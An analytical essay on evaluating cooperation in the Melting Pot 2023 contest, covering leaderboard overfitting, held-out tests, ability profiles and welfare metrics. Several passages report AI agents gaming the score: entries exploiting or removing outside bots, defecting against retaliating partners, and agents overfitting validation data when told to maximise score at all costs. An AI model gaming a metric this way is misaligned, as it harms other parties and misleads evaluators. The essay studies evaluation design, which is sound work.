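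Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much each submission reveals. The organiser sets a margin, and the leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than that margin. The new score is rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the previous best. Random guesses rarely clear the margin, so the attacker learns almost nothing from most of them. In the worst case, the error grows with the cube root of log *k* instead of with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 and the cube root of log *k* by about 1.26.

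The Ladder would have been a poor fit for the Melting Pot practice phase. Its guarantee is useful only with many test cases, and the practice phase had 12 scenarios. The guarantee also assumes scores within a fixed range, but the phase's normalised scores had no upper limit. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself lead to severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* banned extra accounts and allowed the organisers to disqualify teams with nearly identical entries.

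A simpler option is to tell teams only whether an entry beat their previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this with AI agents that developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, such as recognising images. Agents given only this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The result may not transfer to a contest like Melting Pot, where developers wanted to know which game an agent had failed in.

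Leaderboard overfitting is often mild in practice. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real contest with 1,785 valid submissions, the rankings barely changed because little overfitting had occurred. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image-recognition models on new images after researchers had reused the original test for years, and ruled out the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting. Kaggle, a large contest platform, ranks entrants on a public part of the test during a contest and on a private part at the end. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that the two scores generally move in parallel, with some exceptions.

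One explanation, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful methods usually take few words to describe, so they can't contain much information about one particular test. In their experiments, a new agent could largely reproduce an earlier agent's results from a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The agents overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise their score on it at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, they scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on new data. Entrants had similar access to the public Melting Pot scenarios, because the scenarios came with code.

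The 23 Melting Pot teams had 20 submissions each, so they could have received at most 460 overall scores on the practice scenarios. The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest that uses visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With far fewer scores, the Melting Pot teams probably did not learn much about the hidden bots from scores alone, but some tuning to those bots is likely because there were only 12 scenarios.

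### Choosing the best of three entries

Luck can also raise a team's score when only its best entry counts. Suppose a team submits three equally good entries, and each measured score is the true level plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of the three scores exceeds the true level by

3σ / (2√π) ≈ 0.85σ.

Running more episodes shrinks σ in proportion to the square root of their number. If σ were 0.4 with one episode per scenario, the three phases would compare as follows:

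| Episodes per scenario | σ | Expected gain from taking the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| 80 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

Teams probably gained little from submitting several entries in the final, where the confidence intervals around the leading teams' scores barely overlapped. If all teams submit three equally good entries, they gain about the same amount, so their order hardly changes. A team that submits only one is at a slight disadvantage.

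The effect is larger where measurements are noisier. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers submitted two identical copies of a language model to Chatbot Arena and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper recommends limiting the number of versions and publishing every score. Melting Pot already had a limit, and teams had to choose their entries before they saw the final scores. Its organisers could have removed the remaining bias by rerunning each team's best entry in new episodes and ranking teams only on those scores.

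New episodes in the same scenarios would not remove every kind of luck. The winning team submitted one version that preferred red berries and one that preferred green. If more of the held-out bots happened to plant red than green, the red version would score higher no matter how many episodes the organisers ran, but it might do no better in different scenarios.

### A score can generalise without measuring cooperation

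Eight teams beat the best baseline in every phase, which suggests that high scores carried over to new scenarios. If the leading entries had depended heavily on the public bots, their scores should have dropped in the held-out scenarios.

The counts are only indirect evidence. The eight successful teams may not have been the same each time, and teams could revise their agents between the development and practice phases. An entry that dropped from 1.4 to 1.1 would still count as above the baseline. The organisers could learn more by comparing each finalist's score in the 12 practice scenarios with its score in the 39 scenarios nobody had received feedback on. They drew the 12 at random within each game, so if most teams did much better on those, tuning would be a likely cause.

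Even a perfect result on this check would show only that the *focal score* generalises. If the pair in the invented three-player example removes every stranger it meets, it will score as highly in new scenarios as in familiar ones, and it will lower welfare every time. Testing it in a thousand more such scenarios would make the organisers more certain of its score but would give them no reason to think it cooperates.

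A harmful strategy may even generalise particularly well. "Attack anyone who doesn't give the signal" is a short rule with no details about specific bots, so by Bertran and colleagues' reasoning, it should carry over to new scenarios as easily as a short cooperative rule.

Trivedi and colleagues diagnosed the problem differently, writing that several successful agents were "overfitting too much despite the zero-shot generalization structure". The agents did fit the scoring rule too closely, but the contest results contain little evidence that the leading agents did worse on new cases.

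The organisers may still be partly right, because the final was a weak test for overfitting to a whole family of bots. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) distinguish between tests that draw new cases from the same source as earlier ones and tests that exclude anything too similar to what a system has already seen. Melting Pot's final was closer to the first type, and the organisers later suggested that its scenarios might have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected. In Territory: Rooms, for example, the public bots either attacked or did nothing. If the held-out bots mostly did the same, the final could not show how well the winner's strategy works against peaceful neighbours that defend themselves.

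A held-out test can provide evidence of cooperation if agents can score well in its scenarios only by cooperating. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* argues that evaluation should focus on whether agents keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners, but agents may still be able to score well with unfamiliar partners without cooperating. Keeping a scenario secret does not rule this out either, so organisers have to check by studying the best ways to play each scenario.

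### Stricter access rules in Neural MMO

Another multi-agent contest at the same conference in 2023 gave entrants less freedom. In Neural MMO, 128 agents search for food, fight and trade in a large simulated world. Each agent receives a task, such as reaching a place or obtaining an item, and an entrant's score is the share of tasks its agents complete. The contest is mainly competitive, but it shows what tighter rules can achieve.

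| | Melting Pot | Neural MMO |
|---|---|---|
| Design of agents | Free choice, including hand-written programs | Entrants could change the neural network, learning algorithm and rewards |
| Final test | Four known games | Known game with unfamiliar maps and tasks |
| Other players in the final | The organisers' hidden bots | Mostly other entrants' agents |
| Computing power for training | No limit | About eight hours on one high-end processor |
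| Code | Private copy for the organisers; public release for prizes | Organisers inspected and retrained the top five entries |

Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, gave entrants 1,297 training tasks and tested their agents on 63 test tasks. Only 2.1% of the tasks overlapped exactly, but 22.3% did if we ignore details such as which item an agent had to obtain. In a preliminary round, copies of a single entry filled the world. In the final, nine entries with 14 agents each competed together on 256 new maps, along with two untrained agents.

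The leading entry completed 17.1% of its tasks in the preliminary round and 25.2% in the final. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents make tasks harder, and that a strong agent's toughest opponents in the preliminary round were its own copies. The top five entries kept the same order in both rounds, so their ranking carried over to new opponents even though their scores changed.

The organisers also retrained the top five entries from scratch, and four matched their original ranks. The fifth fell somewhat short, which the organisers attributed to chance differences between training runs, not cheating. Its developer had written that entrants could search for lucky random seeds, which raises scores without making agents more capable. Retraining an entry with new seeds would expose this.

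AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2023* rules page for Neural MMO also barred entrants from secretly working out the held-out tasks or writing code to form alliances with other entrants' agents. A similar ban on alliances in Melting Pot would not have covered recognition signals, because the agents using them all came from the same entry.

These precautions made the scores more trustworthy, but the scores still did not measure cooperation. The two teams that tied for first place both stopped their agents from giving items or gold to others. One team explained that such actions did not help because the contest did not consider teamwork. This was sensible, since the contest rewarded agents only for their own tasks. In a contest meant to measure cooperation, it would have been a warning sign, and none of these access rules would have prevented it.

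In *The NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Challenge*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues originally proposed a more demanding test with three sets of hidden tasks: random tasks, tasks that the baseline agent had failed, and hand-written tasks that partly went beyond the training tasks. But the organisers lost 90% of the computing and technical support they had been promised, and had to rewrite the evaluation during the contest.

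### What stricter rules would change

Testing agents in hidden games would stop teams from writing rules or rewards for each game. But agents would then face unfamiliar rules as well as unfamiliar players, and a low score might mean only that they did not understand the game. Organisers could instead collect training programs and run them on the hidden game. Trivedi and colleagues formally define an entry as a learning algorithm that takes a substrate and produces a population, although they collected only finished agents. Training on hidden games would take a lot of compute, since the agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments trained for a billion steps per game, and somebody would have to design the new games. A learning algorithm that meets outsiders while training on a hidden game could also learn to exploit them.

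Creating new partners after submissions close prevents information about them from leaking during development. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar approach in the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether AI systems can fix software problems. Its organisers froze the entries for three months, then tested them on problems reported in the meantime. Sculley and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online, though they did this work at Kaggle and so have an interest in promoting contests.

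Fresh tests are harder to reproduce and to compare from year to year, and new bots need quality control. Trivedi and colleagues tested candidate bots in 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended. New bots made by the same method may also share the old bots' weaknesses, so agents could exploit the new bots just as easily.

Organisers don't need to keep everything about the partners secret. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposes a held-out pool of teammates but recommends giving the agent records of ten games that its new teammates played among themselves, to test whether it can work out their intentions and adapt. The records would be a leak only if developers could use them to tune the agent before the test.

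Human partners are harder to anticipate than bots, and they may retaliate or refuse to be exploited. But tests with people are costly and hard to repeat, which is why Dizdarević and colleagues built their human-like Hanabi bots. To protect the test, they released only 3,079 of the roughly 147,600 human games they had collected. Hanabi players share one score, but in a mixed-motive game, organisers would need to count the human players' scores too, or an agent could win by exploiting them.

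Submission limits slow down entrants who use scores to learn about a hidden test. They also give honest teams fewer chances to find mistakes, and they don't protect scenarios that entrants can run on their own computers. Organisers could keep two submissions a day for the public scenarios but allow only one or two in total for the practice scenarios, which would be enough to reveal a serious failure. They could also leave the practice scenarios out of the final, but the ranking would then be based on fewer scenarios.

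Code review can catch extra accounts, copied entries and explicit rules such as the winner's test for outsiders. It takes experts' time. Reviewers also can't read a trained neural network as they would a hand-written program, though they can inspect the rewards used to train it. The Melting Pot organisers asked for the source code of final entries "solely for validation purposes". The contest rules did not forbid attacks on outsiders, so a reviewer who found such a strategy would have had no clear grounds to disqualify the team.

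## Did the high scorers cooperate better?

The contest ranking shows which entries earned the most points but not which skills earned them. Of two agents with the same average score, one may work well with partners who return favours, while the other does well only when it can ignore everybody else. The organisers had recorded each entry's score in all 51 final scenarios, so researchers could compare its scores in scenarios that seemed to require cooperation against its scores in the rest.

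Marko Tešić and four colleagues did this in *Beyond the high score* (September 2025). Although all five had co-written the contest report, they think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation, and their data support part of this claim.

### Inferring abilities from a pattern of results

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, called Measurement Layouts. Its example is an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If the same agent does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes the most likely. This reasoning works only if the tasks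 vary enough to rule out the alternatives.

To apply the method, researchers describe each task by its demands and write a formula that links those demands and an agent's abilities to its score. A statistics program then estimates the agent's level of each ability from its results, with the uncertainty of each estimate. Researchers can also use the resulting *ability profile* to predict the agent's score on a new task.

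Burden and colleagues tested this on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search a 3D arena for rewards. They used results from 69 tasks to infer how distant and how small a reward each agent could find, whether it favoured left or right, and how erratic it was. The tasks' demands were easy to define because distance and size can be measured, whereas in Melting Pot somebody had to judge whether a scenario required forgiveness.

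### From sixteen labels to seven

Trivedi and colleagues gave every scenario 16 yes-or-no labels for its cooperative demands. Some labels name skills, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following, while others name circumstances, such as time pressure or whether the focal players are visitors. The contest report refers readers to its appendix for an explanation of 12 of the labels, but the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* does not define them. Readers therefore cannot tell, for example, whether "teaching" means the focal agents must teach other players or learn from them.

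Several labels were duplicates because they applied to exactly the same scenarios. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism formed one such group, and teaching and sanctioning formed another. Tešić's team kept only time pressure and teaching, but the choice of names is arbitrary, so an entry with a low "time pressure" ability may instead have trouble choosing partners.

This left 13 distinct labels. The researchers then kept only those that correlated negatively with the scores of the 18 entries that had played 80 episodes per scenario. They reasoned that a demand makes a task harder, so scores should be lower where it is present. Seven labels passed:

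- reciprocity
- forgiveness
- convention following
- teaching
- time pressure
- visitor
- prosocial newcomers

The six labels they dropped include resident, defence and flexibility. The model therefore treats a scenario with none of the seven remaining labels as having no demands, even if the organisers had marked it as requiring defence or flexibility.

### How the model works

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 26 entries. They averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The averaging gave 16 data points per scenario and 816 per entry, or 204 for each of the eight weaker entries.

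For each scenario *i* and label *j*, the model uses one of two numbers:

λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if the label is present, and ρ if it is absent.

θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet demand *j*. ρ, which the paper calls the *base chance*, is the same for every absent label. Both lie between 0 and 1. The predicted score is the product of all seven numbers:

Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇.

The researchers multiply the numbers because they assume strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Actual scores vary around Λᵢ, and another parameter sets how much.

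In a scenario that makes no specific demands, all seven labels are absent and the formula predicts a score of ρ⁷, where ρ is the entry's base chance. The paper describes the base chance as the probability of success in such a scenario, but it is actually the seventh root of that probability. An entry with a base chance of 0.84 has a predicted score of about 0.30. Small differences in base chance therefore matter a lot, since the estimates run from 0.742 to about 0.853 and give predicted scores from 0.12 to 0.33.

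The base chance, ρ, also affects predictions for scenarios with labels. If a scenario has one of the seven labels, its prediction still contains ρ⁶. Only a scenario with all seven would have a prediction without ρ.

### Two entries compared

Two entries show how the model can reverse a ranking. Team_1_id_3 comes from the winning team, and team_4_id_15 comes from a lower-ranked one. Their average estimates for four of the parameters are:

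| | team_1_id_3 | team_4_id_15 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| Visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.700 |

In a scenario without demands, the predictions are 0.837⁷ ≈ 0.29 for the winner's entry and 0.811⁷ ≈ 0.23 for the other. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, they become

0.837⁶ × 0.416 ≈ 0.14 and 0.811⁶ × 0.820 ≈ 0.23.

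The winner's entry loses half its predicted score and falls behind. The other entry's prediction hardly changes, because its reciprocity ability is about the same as its base chance. The same calculation for other labels gives:

| Labels present | team_1_id_3 | team_4_id_15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Convention following | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Visitor | 0.33 | 0.14 |
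| Visitor and reciprocity | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The winner's largest advantage is in visitor scenarios, where the model predicts a higher score for it than in scenarios without demands. That is odd if a demand is supposed to make a task harder. Visitors can score well by exploiting cooperative hosts, so this advantage doesn't show that the winner's agents cooperated well.

The same caution applies to all seven abilities, because the model estimates them from focal scores alone. An entry with a high forgiveness ability scored well in scenarios labelled "forgiveness", whether or not its agents forgave anyone. The profiles leave out background returns, so they can't show whether the other players benefited.

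### What the profiles showed

Higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance. They also did better on some of the abilities, but not consistently.

The winning team did particularly badly on reciprocity. Its three entries had estimates between 0.408 and 0.421, the lowest of all 26, while two of Team 4's entries had the highest, at 0.820 and 0.834. This fits the winner's Prisoner's Dilemma program, which defects against bots that then retaliate.

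Some lower-scoring entries also did better than higher-scoring ones on convention following and on prosocial newcomers. But the winning team's own results raise doubts about what the convention label measures:

| Winner's entry | Convention following | Reciprocity | Base chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| team_1_id_1 | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.824 |
| team_1_id_2 | 0.438 | 0.408 | 0.823 |
| team_1_id_3 | 0.570 | 0.416 | 0.837 |

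The first two entries are almost identical except in convention following. The team's red-berry and green-berry versions could explain the difference, though the paper does not match them to entry numbers. If so, one entry got a higher "ability" score because its fixed colour happened to match what more of the bots were planting, not because it was better at following conventions.

The researchers found no significant differences between entries in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure, and suggest that too few scenarios had these labels. For team_1_id_3, the 94% interval for teaching ability is 0.611 to 0.927, compared with 0.379 to 0.452 for reciprocity, so the entries may differ in teaching even though the data can't show it. For time pressure, the published estimates do suggest a difference between some entries, since the intervals for team_1_id_3 (0.310 to 0.479) and team_4_id_15 (0.494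 to 0.770) don't overlap.

### How well the model predicts scores

The researchers tested the model by fitting it to 80% of each entry's data points and predicting the rest. They compared it with guessing the entry's average score, and with three *assessors*, models that predict scores from the labels without estimating abilities. These were a linear regression, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and TabPFN (a neural network for tables of data).

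All four models beat the average for most entries. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the linear regression and the Measurement Layout, so researchers who want a readable profile give up a little accuracy.

However, the check was easier than predicting results in new scenarios. A typical entry has 816 data points, 16 from each of 51 scenarios, and the researchers used 653 of them for fitting. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they must have used at least one scenario for both fitting and testing. If they split the points at random, as is usual, they had already fitted the model to other episodes of nearly every scenario in the test. Good predictions would then show that the labels capture stable differences among these 51 scenarios, but not that they would work for a new one.

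The uncertainty intervals have a similar problem. The model treats the 16 blocks from a scenario as separate evidence, although they all involve the same game and the same kind of bots. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for predicting how an entry would do in other scenarios with the same labels.

For several entries, none of the models predicted scores well. The paper is inconsistent about the worst cases. Its text lists team_12_id_19 and team_11_id_26 as exceptions that did not beat the average, but a figure caption lists only team_11_id_25. The researchers discussed ability profiles only for entries where the Measurement Layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in test scores (R² > 0.25).

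This is a sensible way to avoid interpreting profiles that don't fit, but it may have excluded some good cooperators. If an agent does equally well whatever a scenario demands, the labels can't explain any of the variation in its scores, so its R² will be close to zero and the comparison will leave it out.

### Did the leaders profit where cooperation wasn't needed?

Tešić and colleagues infer from the base chances that leading entries may have succeeded by "exploiting a weakness in the evaluation framework". They point out that the winner had written a separate program for each game, and that several learned entries had similarly high base chances.

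But general competence, which the researchers also mention, could produce the same pattern. An agent that finds short paths and aims well will earn more in most scenarios, whether or not they require cooperation. If one entry scores exactly 20% more than another in every scenario, its base chance and all its abilities in the model are higher by a factor of the seventh root of 1.2, or about 2.6%. A base chance of 0.811 would become 0.832, a clear difference because the model estimates this number to within about 0.01. A reciprocity ability of 0.820 would become 0.842, well inside its interval of 0.744 to 0.905. The more competent entry would therefore seem to differ only in its base chance, even though its abilities were higher by the same proportion.

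General competence doesn't explain the winner's low reciprocity, however, because its entries did much worse in the reciprocity scenarios than expected from their other results. So the profiles are fairly good evidence that a team could win without doing well at reciprocity, and weaker evidence that leading teams won *because* many scenarios required no cooperation.

The researchers' choice of labels also biases the analysis towards their conclusion. If the leading entries had mastered some cooperative skill, they might have scored well in the scenarios that required it. The label for that skill would then have correlated positively with scores, and the researchers would have dropped it. This selection left seven labels that correlated with lower scores among the 18 stronger entries, so it is unsurprising that these entries tended to do better in scenarios without them. The researchers acknowledge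 that the dropped labels might represent important abilities, but they had too little data to study them.

A label can also be associated with low scores just because it is common in a game where scores are low. In the public scenarios, bots that reciprocate or retaliate appear in five of the nine Clean Up scenarios and three of the six Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, but in none of the seven scenarios for the other two games. If the final scenarios were similar, the "reciprocity" label partly reflects which game was played, and an agent that was bad at gathering tokens would seem to lack reciprocity.

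The model can't separate these explanations because it has no term for the game, which the researchers say they didn't have enough data to include. An earlier, simpler version in the contest report included all four games and the labels resident, visitor, defence and flexibility. In that version, team_1_id_3 was strong on visitor, defence and flexibility but weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This may be the same weakness that appears as low reciprocity in the later model.

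The earlier results also suggest that the game matters a great deal. When Trivedi and colleagues used XGBoost to predict scores, the most important features were the visitor label and two of the games, Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. Their Measurement Layout reduced the mean squared error for team_11_id_26 from 0.120, the error from guessing the entry's average score, to 0.012. The later model leaves out the games and, according to the text, fails to beat the average for this entry. The two analyses used differently prepared data, so the comparison isn't clean. But the entry probably plays some games much better than others, since its results were easy to predict with the games included and hard to predict without them.

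A more direct test would compare entries within each game. If the leaders gained most of their advantage where cooperation was unnecessary, they should be further ahead in the unlabelled Clean Up scenarios than in the labelled ones, and the same should hold in the other games. Tešić and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could run this test.

### Better labels for future contests

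*Beyond the high score* recommends that future organisers define demands more carefully, avoid duplicate labels and include each demand in enough scenarios. It also suggests that future models treat each game as a source of bias, because a game may make some abilities easier to display than others.

These changes would address most of the problems above. Another recommendation, that labels should ideally correlate negatively with scores, is riskier. It makes sense as a check on whether a demand is difficult, but if organisers use it to select labels after seeing the results, they will again discard whatever the entrants learned to do well.

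Organisers could instead fix the labels before the contest and build scenarios in matched pairs. In Clean Up, for example, they could keep the map and the number of focal players the same and change only whether the bots clean in response to others or never clean. The choice of game could then not explain a difference in an entry's scores, although the extra work that free riders leave for everyone else still could. Repeating the comparison in the Prisoner's Dilemma would show whether an entry's trouble with reciprocating partners extends beyond Clean Up.

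The contest's organisers could also grade some demands by degree, as the Animal-AI Olympics did with distance and size. The contest already had bots that retaliate after one, two or three defections. With a separate scenario for each threshold, organisers could measure how an entry's score changes as its partners become less tolerant. This would be more informative than a single yes-or-no label for reciprocity, especially if the organisers reported the bots' returns alongside the entry's own.

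## Changing what is scored and how results are combined

Harder tests and clearer labels don't change entrants' incentive to maximise the focal score. Organisers can change that incentive by scoring something else in each scenario. They also have to decide how to combine scores from different games, and this choice can change the winner even if every individual score stays the same.

### Five outcomes of one small game

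The invented game with two focal players and one background player had two outcomes: all three kept the peace, or the pair removed the background player. Three more outcomes help compare scores. In "profitable removal", the pair gains more than the background player loses. In "giving in", the background player is aggressive and the pair lets it take what it wants. In "idling", nobody does much.

| Outcome | Rewards (focal, focal, background) | Focal score | Total welfare | Background return | Product | Lowest reward | Equality |
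|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Removal | 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Profitable removal | 5, 5, 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Giving in | 2, 2, 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Idling | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Equality here is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Under the focal score, the two kinds of removal take the top two places.

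### Total welfare

The simplest replacement is W, the sum of all players' rewards. Peace now scores higher than ordinary removal, but profitable removal and giving in both score higher than peace. Both total 10, even though the pair takes everything in profitable removal and surrenders most of it when giving in.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs show how this could mislead a contest:

| Partner | Focal player's move | Rewards (focal, partner) | Total | Product | Lower reward |
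|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Defect | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Cooperate | 0, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A player who wants to maximise the total should cooperate even with a partner that always defects, because the two then earn 5 instead of 2, although the defector gets all 5. One of the contest's public scenarios contains such defectors, and an entry could raise its total there by letting them prosper, even though Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that antisocial players could not easily exploit. The same applies to free riders in Clean Up, whose apples count as much as anyone else's. Free riders who prosper may also attract imitators over time, but the test does not measure this harm because the bots do not learn.

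Trained agents can reach a high total while dividing the work and rewards very unequally. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents to play Clean Up with different kinds of concern for one another. The most productive groups, whose agents got a bonus based on the others' average reward, collected 1,530 apples. But they had split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest agents doing 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earning nothing. Groups of inequality-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards from what they observed collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

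Total welfare (W) is also an imprecise measure of an entry's performance in visitor mode. When one focal player joins seven bots, most of W comes from the bots, so an entry may get a high total simply because the bots are productive. Comparing W with the total when a neutral visitor plays the same scenario would remove this advantage.

### Background return as a bonus or a minimum

Ranking entries by the background return, B, alone puts giving in first. Organisers might instead add B to the focal score, F, as a bonus and rank entries by F + λB, where λ sets the size of the bonus. In the example, peace scores 3 + 3λ, profitable removal scores 5, and giving in scores 2 + 6λ. Peace beats profitable removal only if λ is above 2/3 and beats giving in only if λ is below 1/3, so no bonus of this kind can put peace first.

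If organisers require a background return of at least 2.5, only peace and giving in remain as valid outcomes, and peace has the higher focal score. The focal players have no reason to give an aggressor more than the minimum.

A fixed minimum would be too strict in scenarios where bots earn little with anyone, so organisers could set it as a share of what the same bots earn with a neutral group. They should probably waive it for bots that attack or always defect, since otherwise an entry could fail for defending itself. Applying the minimum separately in each scenario would stop entrants from offsetting harm in one with generosity in another.

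Entrants could still take as much as the rule allows. If the pair takes half a point from the third player and wastes some of it, the rewards might be 3.2, 3.2 and 2.5. The entry passes and gets a higher focal score than it would under peace, though the total falls from 9 to 8.9. The average background return can also meet the minimum when one bot earns nothing, because two bots that earn 5 and 0 average 2.5. Organisers could prevent this by applying the minimum to each bot's return, averaged over many episodes.

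### Nash welfare and the worst-off player

*Nash welfare* multiplies the players' rewards instead of adding them. Taking the Nth root turns the product back into the units of a single reward:

NW = (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N)^(1/N).

This gives 3 for peace, 2.88 for giving in and 0 for both kinds of removal. A high reward for one player can't make up for another player's zero. The Rawlsian measure, which is the lowest reward, gives 3, 2 and 0 for the same outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, both measures favour cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector, which is closer to what the organisers wanted than maximising the total.

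The measures also differ in Chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models in two-player games, notes that total welfare in Chicken is often the same whether both players cooperate or only one concedes. Nash welfare and the lowest reward are highest only when both cooperate. The benchmark still mainly reports total welfare because the measures largely agree across its games.

Nash welfare has another advantage when players' rewards are on different scales. Doubling one player's rewards doubles the product for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. With a sum, doubling one player's rewards gives that player more weight.

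But the product of the players' rewards is meaningless when some rewards are negative, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other rewards are. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers would first have to make all payoffs strictly positive. The usual solution is to add a constant to every reward, which can change the result. With the original rewards, peace beats giving in by 27 (3 × 3 × 3) to 24 (2 × 2 × 6). After adding 2 to each reward, giving in wins by 128 (4 × 4 × 8) to 125 (5 × 5 × 5). The larger the constant, the closer the ranking gets to a ranking by total welfare. An organiser therefore has to fix the constant before seeing any results.

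Two of the contest's public Territory: Rooms scenarios contain bots that do nothing and earn nothing. In these scenarios, Nash welfare without a constant and the lowest reward would both be zero for every entry, whether its agents fought over the map or shared it peacefully. Organisers could fix this by leaving these bots out of the calculation, provided the bots earn nothing with any entry. If they left out every bot that earned zero, they would also ignore bots that earned nothing because an entry's agents harmed them.

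The lowest reward also doesn't reflect gains by the other players. An entry that raises two players from 3 to 10 gets no credit if the third stays at 3. Noise also tends to make the lowest measured average too low. If all players have the same true average, the expected error is 0.85σ with three players and about 1.77σ with sixteen, where σ is the standard deviation of each player's measured average.

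For both measures, organisers should average each player's reward over episodes before combining players. In Escape Room, one of the games that Mohamed and colleagues used, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to pull a lever so that the other two can collect 10 each. The lowest reward in any successful episode is −1, whether or not the agents take turns. Over many episodes, each agent averages 3.4 points if they take turns, but with fixed roles the same three average −1. Averaging over episodes first works if each player keeps its identity from one episode to the next. In a contest that draws new bots for every episode, organisers would have to track each type of bot instead.

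In Clean Up, agents in the most productive groups averaged about 300 apples, but those groups' Nash welfare was only 70. Groups that shared the work had a Nash welfare of 270, the same as their average. When Mohamed and colleagues compared training methods, the best by total reward let agents see one another's true rewards, while the best by Nash welfare made agents estimate them. But in Commons Harvest, where players must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow, the highest Nash welfare came from a control method that used no information about others, so a good group outcome does not prove that agents take others into account.

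### Inequality

The equality figures above apply to all three players the measure that Leibo and colleagues proposed for background players only. Another common measure is the Jain index,

J = (Σᵢ Rᵢ)² / (N Σᵢ Rᵢ²),

which is 1 when all players earn the same and 1/N when one player earns everything. Both give 0.67 for removal.

Neither equality measure is suitable as the only score, because a group that does nothing is as equal as one at peace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always defect are as equal as two who always cooperate. An entry could also raise its equality score by destroying its own points. These measures are useful mainly alongside a measure of how much the group produces.

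*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) put 20 language models in charge of distributing tasks among recipients with different abilities, and measured both return on investment and the Gini coefficient. Most models favoured productivity and accepted severe inequality. Models that ranked highly for general conversation were not reliably better at the task, so a leaderboard of general ability would not have revealed this trade-off.

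### What group scores reveal, and what they hide

Paliskara and Namchittai chose requests that current models could handle, so that poor results would reflect trouble with coordination. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a token budget too small for everyone's jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best achievable value. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30%, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all users scored 64%. Among GPT-5.6-sol agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Testing one agent with one user would not reveal these problems.

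Their clinic environment uses an even simpler group score. The calendar is full, so an urgent patient can get an appointment only if another patient loses one. The agents succeed if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. A score for the urgent patient alone would leave out the person whose loss made the success possible, as the focal score does.

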